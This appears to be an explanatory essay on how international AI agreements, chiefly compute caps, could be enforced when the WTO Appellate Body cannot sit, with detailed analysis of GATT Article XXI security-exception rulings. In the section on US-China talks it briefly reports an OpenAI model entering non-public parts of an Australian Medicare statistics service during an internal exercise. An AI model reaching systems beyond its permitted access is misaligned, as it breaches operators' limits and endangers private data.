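# Enforcing international AI agreements when no dispute settlement body can rule

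## What enforcement requires and where AI agreements stand

An international AI agreement is a promise between states about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build or use artificial intelligence. Most so far are political statements with no legal force. Researchers have proposed stronger agreements, chiefly ones that limit the computing power used to build the largest AI models. Enforcing them would run into an old problem in international law, which has no police and only the courts that states have agreed to use. If one government allows a model that it promised to forbid, another government has to notice, convince others that it happened, and respond.

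The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties, gave its members compulsory rulings on their disputes and a standing appeals court, the Appellate Body. Since December 2019, that court has had too few judges to hear a case. Drafters of AI agreements now have to allow for the possibility that no one can rule on a breach.

### The four tasks

Enforcement can be divided into four jobs: writing a rule precise enough that a state can clearly break it, collecting evidence of what the state did, determining from that evidence whether it broke the rule, and responding in a way that leaves the state worse off than if it had complied.

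A dispute over bananas in the 1990s shows who did what when the WTO's system worked. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, gave better market access to bananas from former European colonies than to Latin American ones. Governments had written rules against this into the trade treaties. The United States and four Latin American countries brought the complaint and assembled the case. A panel, the group of experts that gives the first ruling in a WTO dispute, found against Europe in 1997, and the Appellate Body upheld most of its findings. Europe's revised scheme still broke the rules, and in 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade a year. American customs officials then charged the extra duties.

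So the court supplied the finding, and with it a permission to respond that came with a ceiling. It did not write the rule, it had no inspectors, and it never collected a cent. (Panels may ask for information and consult experts, but they work mostly from what the parties bring them.)

Permission matters because without it, a state responding to a breach can look like the lawbreaker. Suppose a state stops honouring a treaty because it believes its partner cheated, and the partner denies it. Other governments see two states accusing each other, but only one has openly suspended its obligations. A ruling from a body that both states accepted in advance settles which of them broke the treaty first, and other governments can act on it without running their own investigations.

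Without a court, an agreement loses the finding of breach and the permission to retaliate, but it keeps whatever else the parties have built. Washington and Moscow ran nuclear arms control this way for decades, with inspectors and data exchanges but no judge. AI is in a worse position because it also lacks a rule to enforce and evidence of breaches, which a court would not have provided.

### Compute, and why chips are the handle

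A rule needs a measurable quantity so that breaches can be identified. In AI the best candidate is compute, the computing power used to train or run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, developers adjust these numbers step by step until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Using the finished model is called inference, and the same chips can be used for this and for training.

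The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its chips perform. A run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each perform 5 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second needs 2 x 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.3 million days of work by a single chip. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in a little over three weeks, while one with 100 chips would need 63 years. Counting cooling and networking, each chip draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, so the larger site needs over 100 megawatts, roughly what a small city uses. This makes such a run hard to carry out at a small, hidden site.

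The case for governing AI through its hardware rests mainly on this physical bulk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, bases the case on five properties of compute. Compute is necessary, and the amount used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. It is detectable because big clusters occupy big buildings. It is excludable because suppliers can refuse to provide chips, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied and spread. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and measure what they do. It is concentrated because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

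Even developers cannot reliably check whether a model complies with a rule about its internal properties, such as a ban on dangerous tendencies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything about the model to another party. By contrast, one state could plausibly show another, now or soon, the amount and location of its compute and how that compute is split between training and inference.

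A compute cap, an agreed limit on the FLOP of any one training run, has real weaknesses. A developer can rent data centre capacity in a country outside the agreement. Experts also disagree about whether chips could carry tamper-proof monitors that rival states would trust. Optimists estimate that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists call it impossible. The most serious weakness is that a FLOP total measures the computation used in training, which is only an indirect measure of how capable the resulting model will be. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes Chinese researchers as remarkably inventive with far less computing power than their American rivals have. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the point to warn Americans about their lead, but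 it applies equally to a compute cap. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a cap that blocks a model this year may allow an equally capable one later. The cap still seems the best available place to start, because the alternatives don't yield a rule that anyone could check.

### Why trade law comes into it

Chips are traded goods, so an AI agreement that restricts their export raises issues under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods, whether or not its drafters intend it to. Article XI forbids members, with some exceptions, to ban or restrict exports by means other than duties. Article I requires them to treat each other's trade alike. A government that bars sales of advanced chips to one country while allowing them to others violates both articles unless an exception applies.

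The most natural penalty for breaking a compute cap is to cut off the offender's chip supply, but the offender could challenge that as a trade measure. China filed a similar complaint at the WTO in December 2022 against American controls on chip exports, and the United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security and not for the WTO to judge.

The controls have since broadened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the US company Nvidia, was the best that China could buy under licence. That week the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese firms' use of AI chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Renting computing power from a foreign data centre is trade in services, which falls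 under a separate WTO treaty with its own security exception. One policy on compute can therefore raise questions under two WTO treaties.

Diplomats have also combined AI with trade. China's commerce ministry announced that the first official US-China dialogue on AI in the autumn of 2026 took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

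### What the United States and China have agreed

Days after that dialogue, President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed on a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. They match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" where the Chinese text has an AI dialogue. SI is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the difference may be only in vocabulary. In a treaty it would matter, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, and a state that wanted to escape an obligation could argue that it covered only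 those systems.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public document names the people who would staff the incident channel, defines a reportable incident, or sets out what a government should do on receiving an alert. The same report describes a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, no public rule would have settled whether Washington had to alert Beijing, so staying silent would not have been an identifiable violation.

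Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says that the dialogue and the channel come without enforcement or verification, and so are not arms control. Lonergan advises judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to be less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. That seems fair, since a hotline can prevent a war without containing any enforceable promise. The channel contains nothing to enforce now, but it might help a later agreement, because a state that suspects a breach needs somebody on the other side to ask.

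Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, AsiaOne reports. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

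Even a signed version would be hard to enforce. Two of its key words are vague. Nobody has said how large an operation must be to count as "major", or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in four seconds is "involved". Evidence of a violation would be even harder to get, because a human approval happens inside a military command system and leaves nothing that a satellite could photograph or an inspector could count. The 2024 promise on which this one seems to build has the same problem. In it, the two countries affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither can check the other's compliance. Such promises may still be worth having, since each government has self-interested reasons to keep them.

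Sheehan thinks that this is about as far as the two powers can go at present. Binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach, so each country should improve its own safety practice and tell the other something of what it does. Sheehan adds that China must not be able to use the dialogue to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. This objection is strong against pledges about safety testing, where half-hearted work is hard to detect. It is weaker against a compute cap, because a state's sincerity does not matter if somebody can check whether it stayed under the FLOP limit. Sheehan also concedes that the modest approach might prove insufficient, in which case governments would need to adapt quickly. Having a treaty design ready would help them do so.

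### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI agreement, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, is a treaty in the full legal sense. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. China did not take part in the negotiations.

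A state must ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound to carry it out. Under Article 30, the convention enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council members. The Council's treaty office publishes a current list of ratifications, where a drafter who plans to rely on the convention can check which states it binds.

The obligations are legally binding on those states. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights and democratic processes from design to retirement. They must also report periodically to a conference of the parties and set up domestic oversight. The convention does not cap compute or provide for inspections.

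Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large military training run could therefore be exempt on more than one ground. A state that invokes an ordinary exception accepts that a rule applies and argues that its conduct is excused, but Article 3 keeps the rule from applying at all, which leaves critics with even less to argue about.

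Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through their conference. No party can take another to court without its consent. Measured against the four tasks, the convention has broad rules, evidence drawn largely from states' reports about themselves, and no compulsory way to reach a finding.

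### Two obstacles

Even if Washington and Beijing went further and agreed on a numerical limit for training runs, a government that exceeded it could still answer that its security required the run. Treaties commonly contain a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. The best known is Article XXI of the GATT. Some governments, including the United States, read that article as self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides for itself whether its conditions are met. On that reading, no outside body may reject the state's justification, however weak it is.

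The other obstacle is that the WTO's Appellate Body cannot sit. If the victim cuts off chip sales and the dispute reaches a WTO panel, the losing side can appeal to that body, and the panel's ruling then has no legal effect. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void." It makes the security exception more dangerous, because the obvious check on a far-fetched national security claim is a binding ruling.

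## When a state says national security excuses a breach

Governments wrote Article XXI of the GATT in 1947, and its text has not changed since. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter, for example by joining an embargo that the Security Council has ordered. Almost all the argument is about paragraph (b), which covers any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action fits one of three descriptions:

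- (i) it relates to "fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived", such as plutonium and uranium ore;
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The WTO's treaties on services and on intellectual property contain nearly the same words, so a ruling on one bears on all three.

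The phrase "which it considers" in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the security exception, lets a member judge something for itself, but it is unclear how much. The member might judge only whether its action is necessary, or it might also define its own security interests. On the widest reading, it even decides whether there is an emergency, so the exception's listed conditions would not limit it. In 1975, Sweden invoked the spirit of the article to put quotas on imported shoes, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

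Such cases were rare, and governments seldom challenged them. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, for more than seven decades members used the exception only for narrow purposes and in exceptional circumstances, but then trade restrictions in the name of security spread. No WTO panel interpreted the exception until a case about Ukrainian freight.

### Russia and the Ukrainian freight

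Ukraine's government fell in February 2014. Its successor signed an association agreement with the European Union instead of joining Russia's trade bloc, the Eurasian Economic Union. Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. On 1 January 2016, the day the trade part of the EU agreement took effect, Russia stopped Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan from entering Russia directly from Ukraine. The freight had to go through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards that officials checked as it entered and left Russia. In July 2016, Russia extended the rule to freight for Kyrgyzstan and banned some goods from transit altogether, including the foods on its sanctions list.

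Ukraine took the matter to the WTO, relying mainly on Article V of the GATT, which guarantees freedom of transit. Russia offered no defence under Article V. It said it had acted in response to an emergency that arose in 2014 and had invoked Article XXI(b)(iii), so the panel had no jurisdiction and should merely record the invocation. The United States, a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but reached much the same result. It called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal standard exists for judging what a state considers essential to its security.

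In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel, chaired by Georges Abi-Saab, rejected both arguments. It reasoned first that an international tribunal may decide how far its own jurisdiction extends, and that the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security cases. Russia could escape review only if Article XXI barred the panel from ruling on the question, so the panel had to interpret the article to determine whether it had jurisdiction.

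The panel conceded that the grammar would permit Russia's reading, under which the invoking member decides whether the three descriptions in paragraph (b) apply. But those descriptions exist to limit the discretion that the opening words grant, and they would limit nothing if the member made that decision. They also concern matters that an outsider can check, such as whether a war is going on and whether the government imposed its measure during it. The panel added that on Russia's reading, a member's trade obligations would exist only for as long as that member wanted them to.

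The drafting history supported the same conclusion. The GATT took its security clause from the charter of a planned International Trade Organization, which was never created. The panel used the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde's research in the American archives, which found that the US delegation split over the clause in July 1947. The War Department's representative wanted each member to have the power to interpret it alone. Others feared that some countries would abuse this power, and one delegate said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to allow such an easy escape. The delegation voted against the War Department's position. Later that month, a Dutch delegate asked whether the lack of signed peace treaties might count as an emergency that would let the Netherlands protect its farmers. The Americans replied that too wide an exception "would permit anything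 under the sun", and that the drafters were thinking mainly of the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already rigidly controlled its exports and imports.

After deciding that it could review whether there was an emergency, the panel defined one as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise military interests or concerns about law and public order.

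Russia was unwilling to say what its emergency had been. Instead, it asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about whether unrest in a neighbouring country, loss of control over the border, refugees and foreign sanctions would qualify as one. When asked how closely this matched events, Russia's representative pointed to a passage about the annexation of Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine in one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO. The panel accepted this as sufficient. It relied on a UN General Assembly resolution that had treated the situation as an armed conflict, and on the sanctions that several countries had imposed on Russia. It held that it was irrelevant which state was to blame for the emergency.

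The panel left the rest largely to Russia. Each member generally defines its own essential security interests, which the panel described as protecting territory and population from outside threats and keeping order at home. The general duty to perform treaties in good faith sets two limits. A member must describe its interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine, and in more detail the further the situation is from war. Its measures must also meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting those interests. If they do, the member alone decides whether they are necessary.

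Russia passed the test because the panel found its account of its interests "minimally satisfactory", which was enough given the war next door. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were a punishment for its deal with the EU. The panel agreed that the deal had directly prompted them, but saw the deal as part of the same breakdown in relations. It found that restricting freight at a border made insecure by the fighting was close enough to the emergency to be plausible as a security measure. The panel noted that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good case that the restrictions broke the transit rules. Neither side appealed, though the Appellate Body could still hear cases, and WTO members adopted the report that April.

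Ukraine lost, but the ruling gave governments that feared an unreviewable exception a precedent against it. The panel's refusal to consider who was to blame for the emergency is worrying for anyone designing a treaty. Although the General Assembly had condemned Russia for occupying Ukrainian territory, Russia could still rely on the resulting emergency.

### The later panels

The next case involved television piracy. Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster then began copying a Qatari sports network's output on a large scale. Saudi Arabia did not prosecute it, and made it nearly impossible for Qataris to hire Saudi lawyers or travel to the country to defend their rights. In 2020 a panel applied the Russian test to the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property treaty (reviewed in Jaffe 2026, *Export Controls Under the General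 Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia's fear of terrorism was a genuine security interest. It excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers but not the failure to prosecute, because Saudi Arabia could not plausibly protect its people from terrorism by tolerating a pirate that also stole from companies with no link to Qatar.

So a state can fail the plausibility test, although it took an extreme case. Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report in July 2020 to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. It later reconciled with Qatar, and the two governments ended the dispute in April 2022 without WTO members adopting the report.

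In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries its security depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the United States stopped treating the city as separate from mainland China for many purposes and required goods from there to be marked "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained about that. The panels reported within two weeks of each other in December 2022, and the United States lost every case.

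The panel in the Russian case considered the security exception first because Russia argued nothing else. Later panels returned to the usual order, asking first whether the state had broken a rule and then whether an exception excused it. The order matters to a state that wants to keep its accusers from getting a ruling on the breach.

*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), an International Economic Law and Policy Blog post from the day of the Russian ruling, guessed that the United States would easily show an emergency, given its military operations around the world, and would struggle to connect it with steel tariffs. But Jaffe reports that the steel panel found no defect in the connection between the tariffs and the industries they protected. The American defence failed instead because general worries about military supply, even combined with a wish to keep metals available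 for critical infrastructure, did not amount to an emergency in international relations.

The Hong Kong panel held that an emergency had to be a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity", a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. The United States pointed to the erosion of the city's autonomy and of its people's human rights. The panel did not dismiss that concern, and it declined to say that an emergency must always involve military interests. But it found that the situation "has not escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity", as quoted by the customs law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It put the burden on the United States, concluding that the country "has not demonstrated" an emergency (WTO, 2022).

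The United States did not comply with the rulings. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative said that it "does not intend to remove the marking requirement", *The Spokesman-Review* reported. In January 2023 the United States appealed all the reports to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear them. USTR's page on the Hong Kong dispute, *Origin Marking Requirement*, lists the case as pending. The United States raised the steel and aluminium tariffs to 50% in 2025.

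No state has yet withdrawn a measure because a panel rejected its security defence. WTO members have adopted only one of these panel reports, the one in which the defence succeeded.

### Who should decide

The United States has held the same view under presidents of both parties, and its case is better than its critics tend to admit. Under the article, "nothing" in the GATT prevents a member from taking "any action" which "it considers necessary". USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022), filed in the Hong Kong case, argues that the plain meaning of these words makes all of paragraph (b) self-judging. The panel in the Russian case had admitted that the grammar could support that reading.

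Trade panels may also lack the competence to judge security claims. In USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021), American lawyers told the Hong Kong panel that a security interest rests on "an inherently political and subjective judgment". Trade experts have no intelligence service and can't compel a state to share its secrets, which paragraph (a) of Article XXI allows it to withhold. In the Russian case, three experts had to work out the nature of an emergency from a hypothetical question and a passage in someone else's report.

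Practice in the GATT's early years also gives the American view some support. In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing export licences for goods bound for eastern Europe. Jaffe found in the archives that the GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the licensing discriminated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the members did vote on whether the United States had failed in its obligations, which is a form of review.

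In March 2026, shortly before a ministerial conference, the United States proposed in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation of all three security exceptions. Each member would determine for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances was present. Once a member invoked an exception, a panel "would not review that invocation" and would only note it in its report. The paper calls litigation over essential security futile because no ruling will change a government's mind about what its security requires, and the record since 2019 makes that hard to dispute.

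The proposal closely follows one that the Biden administration made in December 2024, but it omits a remedy for states affected by a security measure. The earlier text let them bring a non-violation complaint, a claim that a state has lost benefits even though nobody broke a rule. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), another post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, asks whether the Trump administration still accepts that remedy. The answer matters because, without compensation, a state could use an unreviewable exception and owe nothing to those it harmed. The idea was already around in 1947, when an American delegate told an Australian one that nobody could accuse a member of violating the Charter by acting under the security clause, but that a member who suffered from the action could still seek redress.

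Adopting such an interpretation takes a three-quarters majority of the WTO's members, and the same provision forbids them to use an interpretation to amend a treaty. There do not seem to be enough votes. In the Russian case, Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union and Turkey all accepted some degree of review. Singapore came closest to the American position. It called the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective" and would have limited a panel to asking whether a state had acted in good faith and without caprice.

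Supporters of review answer that if no one can examine a state's use of the exception, it would cover every obligation in the treaty, including those that have nothing to do with security. A state that lowers its tariffs in exchange for access to another's market could lose that access whenever the other side cited security. The WTO panel in the Russian case called this treating the exception as an "incantation". It also said that a member would violate good faith, for example, by simply relabeling the trade interests it had bargained over as security interests. Without review, only the member's own restraint would prevent this, and the spread of security tariffs suggests that members are showing less restraint.

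The panels seem to have the better argument on the text and the history. The Americans who drafted the clause considered a fully self-judging version and voted it down. Listing three circumstances would also make little sense if the list was not supposed to exclude anything. The American argument from futility concerns whether a government will obey a ruling. Both arguments can be right, because a panel may be entitled to reject a security claim and still be unable to change the state's behavior.

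China's position lies between the two. As a third party in the Russian case, China said the panel had jurisdiction but should use "extreme caution". It said panels should prevent abuse of the exception while respecting a member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests, and that members should invoke the exception in good faith. The panel adopted a similar test.

Beijing has since challenged American tariffs and chip controls, stressing abuse of the national security exception. But it also has its own restrictions to defend. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, citing their potential military uses, though it later eased some of these controls. A lightly reviewed exception suits a government that expects to be both complainant and defendant. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because the two powers start from different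 positions and China has argued in a formal proceeding that others may review a claim of national security.

### How the International Court of Justice reads such clauses

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has dealt with security clauses both with and without the words "it considers".

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over its support for the Contra rebels, the mining of Nicaraguan harbours and, later, a trade embargo. Part of the case rested on a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In its 1986 judgment the court held that it could decide for itself whether the measures were necessary. It contrasted the treaty's wording with that of Article XXI of the GATT, which covers action a state "considers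 necessary", and found that neither the mining nor the embargo had been necessary. In a 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the court took the same approach to a similar clause and found the attacks unjustified.

Lawyers who favour the American reading of Article XXI often cite the contrast in the Nicaragua judgment, since it implies that the words "it considers" limit what a court can review. The court did not have to decide how far they limit it. The WTO panel in the Russian case did not rely on either judgment because the clauses in them lacked those words.

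The International Court of Justice considered a clause of this kind in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). A French judge, Bernard Borrel, had died in Djibouti in 1995, and Djibouti used a treaty on mutual help in criminal cases to ask France for its investigation file. The treaty allowed a state to refuse a request if it "considers" that complying would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France refused, and argued that the clause left the decision wholly to France. The court agreed that France had very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. It accepted the French investigating judge's explanation, that there were intelligence documents throughout the file, as a reason the treaty allowed.

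The court still declared France in breach on one point. A separate article of the treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and France had not passed its reasons on to Djibouti.

Under both the International Court of Justice's judgment in Djibouti v. France and the WTO panel's ruling on Russia's transit restrictions, a tribunal with jurisdiction may ask whether a state invoked a security exception honestly, even where the clause lets the state judge for itself. Neither test is demanding. But in Djibouti v. France the court could also enforce France's duty to give reasons without reviewing its security judgment, and drafters of an AI agreement could include a similar duty. Such review depends on the court having jurisdiction, which states are free to accept or refuse. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the hearings on the merits, and in 1985 it announced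 that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

### AI chips under the test

China's December 2022 WTO complaint about American chip controls (DS615) would be the obvious case for deciding how Article XXI applies to computing power. China claims breaches of Articles I, X and XI of the GATT and of three other WTO treaties. It also objects that the controls cover goods made outside the United States with American technology, so other countries have to follow the same restrictions. China expanded the complaint in 2023 and again in January 2025. The United States agreed to consultations, which must take place before any panel is set up.

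China's WTO complaint about US chip controls has not gone beyond consultations, Jaffe reported in 2026. WTO rules let a complainant ask for a panel if consultations have not settled the dispute within 60 days, so China could have done so in early 2023. It has not explained the delay. A ruling for China would be appealed to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case, while a ruling against it would establish that the US controls were lawful. Leaving the complaint open maintains the accusation and has no downside for China. In the nearest precedent, South Korea complained in 2019 about Japanese controls on three materials its chip makers needed, then withdrew the case in 2023 before any panel ruled.

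No panel has therefore decided whether a security export control breaks the GATT's basic rules, or whether Article XXI excuses it. Jaffe considers even the first question open. GATT members have tended to go straight to the exception, and nobody has won a case under Article I against an export control. The argument under Article XI looks stronger, because that article explicitly mentions export licences and earlier panels have condemned licensing systems that leave officials free to refuse. Much would still depend on the exception, and so on which of the three descriptions fits a chip.

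The exception for fissionable materials hardly applies to chips, which contain no uranium or plutonium. It covers measures "relating to" such materials, and the WTO's Appellate Body has read that phrase in another GATT article as requiring "a close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A ban on selling processors to a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads might qualify, but a ban on selling them to a whole country would not.

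Jaffe thinks Washington's best argument is that its chip restrictions concern goods supplied to a military establishment. The Hong Kong panel noted that the exception's first two descriptions, unlike the third, do not depend on how grave a situation is, so the United States would not have to prove a crisis. The words "directly or indirectly" also extend to commercial goods that end up with an army. Jaffe draws on a test that the lawyer Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021, which asks how likely the goods are to reach the military, how sensitive and how widely used they are, and whether there is military tension involving the state that restricts them. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban. Jaffe thinks this makes restrictions on ordinary commercial chips more likely to pass the test.

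This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but the evidence shows only that some chips reach the army. The text concerns trade carried on "for the purpose of" supplying a military establishment, and most Chinese buyers want chips for chatbots, advertising and cars. Czechoslovakia raised this problem in 1949, warning that practically everything could be an element of "war potential". Washington also licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which weakens any claim that advanced chips in Chinese hands are by their nature military supplies. A panel that followed the wording closely might accept controls on buyers with military links but reject a ban on sales to everyone. No panel has ever applied this description, so a panel could decide either way on a general ban.

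The United States would have the most trouble proving an emergency in international relations. It has lost on this point twice. The Hong Kong panel required a near-breakdown in relations, and that threshold is hard to meet while the American and Chinese presidents exchange visits and their officials hold a dialogue on AI. A war over Taiwan would meet it immediately.

A government also could not easily argue that advanced AI is in itself an emergency of this kind, because the phrase refers to relations between states. A dangerous model in a company's data centre might threaten the whole world and still not qualify until governments came into conflict over it.

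If the controls did fit one of the descriptions, Washington would probably pass the good-faith test. It has said repeatedly that it wants to slow China's military modernisation, and no panel has yet found a state's security interest insufficient. China answers that the American export control statute also lists preserving leadership in science and technology as a goal, which looks more like the relabelled trade interest that the panel in the Russian case warned about. Jaffe rates the defence as a whole "somewhere between likely and a close call".

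### When the breach is of a compute agreement

The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT begins with the words "Nothing in this Agreement", so it cannot excuse a state for breaking another treaty. A government that exceeded a compute cap would have to find an excuse in the cap agreement itself or in general international law.

GATT Article XXI would matter to the victim of a breach if it responded by cutting off chip exports and then had to defend the cut-off at the WTO. If the offender had trained its forbidden model for its armed forces, the victim could argue, with a good chance of success, that further chips would supply a military establishment. That argument would be weaker if a private company had trained the model to sell office software and the government had failed to stop it. The article's exception for emergencies would not apply either, unless relations between the two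 states had collapsed. The victim's legal defense would therefore be weakest when responding to what may be the most common kind of breach. Paragraph (c) would cover a cut-off ordered by the Security Council, but any of five states can veto such an order, including the two most likely to be parties to the agreement.

The offender's defence depends largely on whether the cap agreement has a security exception. If it has none, the offender can still plead necessity under general international law. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea. The panel in the Russian case declined to read this last condition into Article XXI.

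If the drafters copied Article XXI into the agreement, the offender could excuse a breach far more easily. Most obligations in a trade treaty have little to do with defence, so a security exception rarely applies to them. A compute cap is entirely about security, and nearly any reason for exceeding it would be a security reason. The good-faith test would stop almost no one, since a more capable model could plausibly help to protect the state that trains it. The offender would then have to show only that its breach fit one of the circumstances the article lists. A model for the armed forces might count as an implement of war. Otherwise, the offender could point to an emergency in its relations with the other party, which might well exist by the time anyone discovered a secret training run.

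## What still works when rulings can be blocked

The United States escaped the steel and Hong Kong rulings just by filing notices of appeal, without having to show that the panels had made a mistake. An appeal can block a ruling because of where it falls in the WTO's procedure, and the earlier steps still work.

### From complaint to retaliation

If consultations between the two governments fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all WTO members, to set up a panel. The accused government can block the request once. The United States did so on 24 November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless every member, including Brazil, agrees to drop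 it, a rule known as negative consensus.

The panel hears both sides and sends its report to all members, who adopt it within 60 days, again by negative consensus. Adoption makes the report binding on the two parties. The loser then gets a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months, to change its law. If the parties disagree about whether it has done so, another panel decides. If the winner is still dissatisfied, it may ask to suspend trade concessions, which normally means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. An arbitrator limits how much it can suspend, and the members approve the request by negative consensus.

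A WTO dispute can still go all the way from complaint to authorised retaliation. In 2018 the United States put duties on Spanish olives, and the European Union complained in January 2019. The United States lost before a panel in 2021 and did not appeal, then lost a second ruling over whether it had complied. In December 2025, almost seven years after the complaint, WTO members authorised the EU to retaliate against up to $13.64 million of American goods a year (WTO, 2025). The United States still argued that the EU could use the permission only for trade related to Spain.

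Either party can block the adoption of a panel report by appealing it, however weak the appeal. The dispute rules forbid members to consider a report for adoption until any appeal is complete, and with no judges to hear it, the appeal is never complete. The loser's time to comply therefore never starts to run, and no arbitrator can set a level of retaliation. Rulings on whether a state has complied can be appealed in the same way, so a loser that let the first report be adopted can still block the second.

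### How the seats emptied

The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. They served four-year terms, renewable once. The WTO's member states chose them by ordinary consensus, so one objection could leave a seat empty. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. Two more terms ran out in December 2019, leaving one member, whose term ended the following year.

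The American complaints about the Appellate Body predate Trump and are more specific than "overreach." USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) sets them out in detail. The rules give the Appellate Body 90 days to decide an appeal, with no exceptions. It mostly met that limit until 2011 and then routinely missed it. Appellate Body members whose terms had expired kept deciding cases. The Appellate Body also reviewed findings of fact, though governments had limited appeals to questions of law, and it expected panels to treat its earlier rulings as precedent unless they had "cogent reasons" not to.

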